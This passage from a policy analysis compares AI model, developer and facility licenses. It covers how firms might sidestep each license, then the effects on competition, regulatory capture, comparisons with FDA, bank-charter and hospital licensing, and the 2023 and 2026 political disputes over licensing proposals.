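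Suppose a company trained that model further, using a tenth as much compute as Meta had, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP counted only the company's own training, the company would not need a license. If the law also counted Meta's training, the total would be about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company would need one.

Counting the original training seems right for substantial changes, but it would also cover a hospital that made small adjustments to improve the model's medical vocabulary. A law could instead set a separate, lower threshold for further training. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, for example, would set a limit of 10²³ FLOP for modifying a model and 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new one. Most small adjustments would stay under the lower limit, but a company could also make some significant changes without reaching it.

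Foreign models create another gap. ControlAI's application license covers products built on a licensed model, but an open model from a country without a licensing law would not have a license. The law would have to state whether companies may use such models. A ban would deny American companies tools that their foreign competitors could download for free. Allowing the models without conditions would give companies a reason to choose ones that no regulator had examined.

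A developer license works poorly against a company that starts from an open model, since the company may spend very little. A facility license would help somewhat more. The company might do its further training at a site too small to need a license, but offering the model to millions of people takes a lot of chips, and a licensed operator could refuse to host an unapproved service. Neither license would stop a small group from running a single copy privately.

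The main drawback of this route is that the company usually starts with a model less capable than the newest closed ones, and its competitors can start with the same model. Epoch AI expects projects that train over the internet to produce larger open models, although these models would probably remain behind the frontier. Tang and Tran suggest that restricting advanced abilities may become harder as open models spread. Strict rules on publishing weights could slow that spread, but only in countries that adopt the rules.

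### Which routes weaken which licenses

In the table below, "evidence" means companies have already done something similar or researchers have measured the trend. "Argument" means the entry depends on reasoning or modeling about how a license would work.

| Route | Model license | Developer license | Facility license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving abroad | Weaker for training, but not for release at home (argument) | Little effect unless the company itself leaves (argument) | Much weaker (evidence from export controls) |
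| Spreading the work | Still applies, but harder to check (argument) | Still applies (argument) | Little effect if the sites are large (evidence); weaker if they are small (argument) |
| Using less compute | Weaker if training FLOP is the trigger (evidence) | Still covers the biggest spenders (evidence), but may miss cheaper imitators (argument) | Weaker over time (evidence) |
| Dividing the company | Little effect if every stage of training counts (argument) | Weaker unless related companies count as one (argument) | Little effect if the whole site counts (argument) |
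| Starting from an open model | Weaker unless the original training counts (argument) | Much weaker (argument) | Weaker for private use, less so for large services (argument) |

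## Effects on competition and incumbents

A license can leave the public worse off if it keeps out new competitors, even if it is easy to enforce and hard to avoid. Computing costs already keep most companies from developing frontier models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the training compute of leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $2.1 billion at $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilization.

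A license could add to this barrier in four ways. It could impose fixed costs that a large firm barely notices, or delay a newcomer while its rivals keep selling. Established firms might influence the rules to their advantage. Officials with broad discretion might favor some applicants over others.

### Fixed costs and delay

Suppose applying for a license and meeting its conditions costs a developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $10 billion annual budget, but 20% of a $50 million one.

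With a model license, much of the cost of licensing recurs for every model. A large developer would pay more in total but could reuse its staff, test equipment and paperwork. A small developer might have to give up trying several designs. With a developer license, the company pays once for everything it builds, so the cost per model is much lower for a firm with ten models than for a startup with one.

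A data center operator pays for a facility license and can spread the cost over its tenants. If an operator with 100,000 H100s kept its chips busy all year and spent $20 million a year on compliance, that spending would add about 2 cents to the cost of each chip-hour. For an equally busy operator with 1,000 H100s that spent $2 million, it would add about 23 cents, or nearly 8% of a price of $3 per chip-hour. Small cloud companies would therefore find it harder to compete with large ones, even if the regulator required much less of them.

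Licensing delays can harm a startup more than licensing fees. A startup that has just trained its first model might have enough cash for a year. If it has to wait six months for a model license, it loses half the time it has to find customers. A large rival might wait just as long for a license for its next model, but it can keep selling its current one.

Under developer licensing, a company would have to wait once, before starting the licensed work. The government would be unlikely to shut down existing developers while it processed their applications, so they would probably keep operating while newcomers waited. Facility licensing would spare a startup this delay if a licensed data center had room for it. Companies that want to build data centers would have to wait instead, and meanwhile the owners of approved sites could charge higher rents.

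### Influence and discretion

Regulators need technical advice, and the people with the most expertise often work for the companies being regulated. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Under a model license, a developer might argue for tests that its own models already pass, or for tight limits on publishing weights, which would hurt competitors that give their models away. Under a developer license, the regulator might base its requirements on the committees and reporting lines of a company with thousands of employees and apply them to one with forty. Facility standards seem harder for a company to shape in its own favor, because many of the security requirements already exist in other fields, but an operator could still lobby the regulator to require an expensive security feature that its own buildings already have.

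The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how officials can use discretion. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 had led to the export controls and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A company can't easily prove that officials should trust it. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best." Noble and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had also filed a court brief opposing the Pentagon's separate actions against Anthropic.

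Discretion protects the firms officials like, which do not always include incumbents. Anthropic was one of the largest AI companies, yet its two best models were offline for 19 days while it negotiated. Anthropic could withstand that, but a startup with one product might have lost its customers in that time.

A developer license would give officials the most discretion if it let them judge whether a company's managers were trustworthy, and a refusal would affect everything the company does. A model license ties officials' decisions more closely to test results, although weak tests leave a lot to judgment. Facility licenses leave the least room for favoritism, provided their conditions are things an inspector can count or time.

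Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes that the agency hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards and not disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' evaluations or dangerous capabilities. A developer could challenge a penalty in an expedited court review. A licensing law could include similar rules for license refusals, though a small company would still need enough money to go to court.

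### What happened in other licensed industries

Medical devices are a good comparison for model licenses because the FDA has to approve most high-risk devices individually. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the agency spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months more, on the first device in a new category than on later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length would cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be first in a new category.

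FDA approvals became meaningfully faster when the agency published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what the agency wanted. The delays had little to do with how novel the technology was.

An AI regulator might also be slowest with the first model of a new kind. That model would often come from a leading developer, so smaller companies that followed might benefit from what the regulator had learned. But a seven-month delay would matter much more in AI than in medicine. An AI regulator would also find it harder to publish objective guidelines, since nobody has established tests for the worst risks.

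In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA moved into a category with lighter requirements. Compared with similar devices whose rules stayed the same, they attracted more new firms and more innovation, especially from small and inexperienced companies. Rogers found no measurable increase in serious injuries or deaths from defective devices. But the FDA had years of experience with the devices it moved, so this is weak evidence that a government could safely relax its rules for new AI models.

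A bank charter is more like a developer license, because a new bank needs one before it can open. The number of new US banks fell from more than 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to fewer than one a year afterward, and many people blamed new regulation. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2016) modeled banks' decisions to enter the market, using data from 1976 to 2013. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because the weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable.

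Similarly, if few new AI companies reached the frontier after a licensing law passed, critics might blame the license even though the cost of chips had kept most others out. But the banking study does not show that charters are harmless. Banks needed a charter throughout the period, so the data cannot show how many more would have opened without that requirement.

The comparison for data centers is less encouraging. Many US states require a "certificate of need" before anyone can build or expand certain medical facilities. Stratmann and Koopman (2016), in *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care*, found that states with these programs had 30% fewer hospitals per person than other states, and 14% fewer outpatient surgery centers. The states may also differ in other ways, so the programs might not have caused the whole gap.

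These programs are also unusually friendly to incumbents. Applicants have to show that the area needs another facility, and in many states existing hospitals can object. An AI facility license could avoid both problems if officials considered only whether the site is secure and the operator can control it. If Congress let officials consider whether the country needed another data center, or let rival operators object, the hospital evidence would be much more relevant.

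### The 2023 dispute over licensing

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold. He acknowledged at the hearing that a smaller company might not be able to handle rules that OpenAI could. The following week, Altman and two colleagues wrote in a post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that less capable models should not face "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing three days later.

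Critics thought the companies were trying to protect their lead. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that October that Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." He also signed an open letter organized by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The letter acknowledged that open models carry risks but warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could lead to "concentrations of power in ways that hurt competition and innovation."

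The critics had interests of their own. Meta published the weights of its models, so requiring a license to release a model would have threatened its strategy more than that of OpenAI, which sold access through its own service. It is therefore hard to settle the argument by asking who would have profited.

The two sides disagreed less about ordinary startups than they made it sound, since OpenAI wanted to exempt less capable models. They disagreed more about open models near the frontier, because OpenAI's exemption would have covered open-source projects only below a capability threshold. OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be. If it were just below the best models of 2023, the license would have applied to a handful of companies at first, but to many more as other developers caught up.

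OpenAI did not support licensing for long. In May 2025, when the company was far larger and had more to protect, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous," according to the Washington Post. His testimony is some evidence against the theory that licensing reliably benefits the market leader, though it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted in 2023. A license that slows competitors also slows the leader's own releases, and the leader can't be sure which effect will be larger.

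### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's bill

By 2026 the argument had moved to Anthropic. The company's most prominent critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still chaired the president's science and technology council. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

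The dispute resumed in August 2026, after an investor criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that the company tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors," mainly by exempting companies below certain levels of revenue or spending. Sacks then called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI," referring to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines. He wrote that models would wait in queues for approval while China's developers faced no such constraint.

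Kahn (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, sided with Amodei on this point in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Kahn accepted that restaurant chains can comply with regulations more easily than family businesses, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where only a few companies compete and losing one would matter much more than losing a restaurant.

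In September, Sacks also objected to proposals that would let AI companies slow down together. Sacks wrote that the companies should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted liability and market pressure to discipline the companies instead. An approval process could help a cartel by stopping outsiders from undercutting it. Liability would not create the same barrier to entry, but it would usually apply only after someone had suffered harm.

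#### Who the bill would cover

On October 16, Politico published the bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have independent evaluators assess large developers, but it would not create a license for AI models, companies or data centers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

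In a post the next day, Sacks attacked the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, Sacks wrote, but as drafted the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, Sacks added that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models' compute, and that rich laboratories could afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals.

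Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer much of a barrier. At $3 per H100-hour, a training run of that size costs about $21 million, which many venture-backed startups could afford. The price will probably keep falling.

But Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that trained a $21 million model and spent another $100 million on research would be exempt until its revenue passed $500 million. If the bill keeps both tests, it would not cover most Silicon Valley companies soon. If any of its duties depended on training compute alone, as some of California's do, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

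Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue threshold. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and invited startups to comment on the figures.

陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts only five companies that meet the framework's tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. 陈 argues that the framework would still benefit incumbents, because they could adapt most cheaply and latecomers would have to pay a great deal to join them.

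That criticism seems more persuasive than Sacks's. A high spending threshold does exempt startups, as would a developer license with the $1 billion trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. But a company would cross the threshold just as it was about to challenge the leaders. Over time, the threshold may also cover companies much further behind. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion. A competitor with less than 1% of that could already be above $500 million.

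Legislators could soften the effect by phasing in the duties over a year or two after a company crosses the revenue threshold, or by raising the threshold as the industry grows. An exemption based on size helps competition because it applies regardless of how dangerous a company's model is, so either change would leave some dangerous models without close supervision for longer.

#### Too strict or too weak

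Safety advocates attacked the same bill for being too weak. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, but Anthropic's bill would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. That would reduce a growing startup's costs, but the audits might have little value.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that it would be hard to block a model under the bill. A court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the bill does not tell it to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. According to Stanciuc, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model, and some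 state AI laws would no longer apply.

These provisions would leave officials little room to favor one company over another. They would help Anthropic and any startup that grew large enough for the law to cover it. Hashim thinks the provisions reflect the fears of a company that a capricious government had already targeted.

A bill that critics consider too easy to satisfy fits poorly with the usual account of regulatory capture, in which incumbents ask for strict rules that only they can afford. Anthropic might instead have been using its influence to get mild rules in place before Congress passed stricter ones. That could protect the company from regulation without protecting it much from competitors.

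Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded on social media that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length alongside hostile commentary. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws and was open to discussing the standard for blocking a model, but argued that courts should still apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. The reply mainly answered the safety advocates. Anthropic's clearest response on startups remains Amodei's August defense and the framework's financial tests.

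### Who owns the computing

A facility license would apply to an industry that is already concentrated. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon received about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group.

These shares are only a rough guide to who controls AI chips, because they include ordinary cloud services such as data storage but exclude computing that companies such as Meta keep for themselves. Individual sites give a better sense of the scale. Colossus 1 alone matches about 2,200 facilities at ControlAI's licensing threshold.

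A startup that needs many chips will usually have to rent them from a company, because universities and public laboratories offer little alternative. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, but the change is large.

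A license with a high capacity threshold would mostly apply to firms that are already large. It could still strengthen those firms if new data centers took a long time to approve, because tenants would then have fewer alternatives.

### Operators that compete with their tenants

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX all build AI models and rent out computing power. SpaceX's customers include Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #172*, Google. If a facility license required operators to vet their customers, these companies would have to vet their rivals.

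An operator could misuse this role without openly refusing anyone. It might ask a rival for another document every week until the rival missed its launch date. It might learn from a compliance form that a competitor planned to begin a large training run in March, and rush to release its own model first. It might also interpret a vague safety condition more strictly for a competitor than for its own developers.

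Data center operators already receive some of this information. A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that such deals can give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information and make it harder for developers to switch providers. A tenant can negotiate over what it tells a business partner, but it would have no choice if the license required the disclosure.

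Congress could limit what operators may do with the information. US telecommunications law already does this for telephone companies, which often have to connect calls for their competitors. A carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information to provide a service may use it only for that purpose, not for its own marketing. An AI law could similarly require operators to keep compliance records away from the staff who build and sell models.

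Limiting operators to simple checks and having government inspectors examine the models would be safer still. Setting a short deadline for the operator's checks, and granting access automatically if the operator missed it, would make stalling harder. The tenant could also have its identity verified once and use the result with every licensed operator, so that it could leave an operator it didn't trust.

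None of this would stop an operator from refusing to rent to a rival for commercial reasons, which it can often do today. Congress could require operators to offer spare capacity to all qualified tenants on similar terms, but that would be a much larger intervention than a safety license.

### Developers who rent

The main argument that facility licenses help competition is that small developers don't need a license themselves. A startup could rent 500 chips, verify its identity and start work the same day, while the data center operator dealt with the regulator. The startup would not need an expert in licensing law, and it could change its model every week without asking permission.

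This holds only if the operator is willing to accept the startup as a tenant. Banks, which have to check their customers for money laundering, sometimes drop whole groups of clients because the checks cost more than the accounts are worth. A data center operator might similarly prefer a well-known tenant to a six-month-old company with foreign investors and an unusual research plan. A law could reduce the risk of operators turning startups away by protecting operators from penalties if they made the required checks and the tenant deceived them.

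The argument also depends on where legislators set the capacity threshold. Under ControlAI's threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a cloud company with 1,000 H100s would need a license and might struggle to pay for it. If such companies closed, startups would have to rent more from large operators that are also their competitors. The 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would exempt these small clouds, but also some sites that could train very large models.
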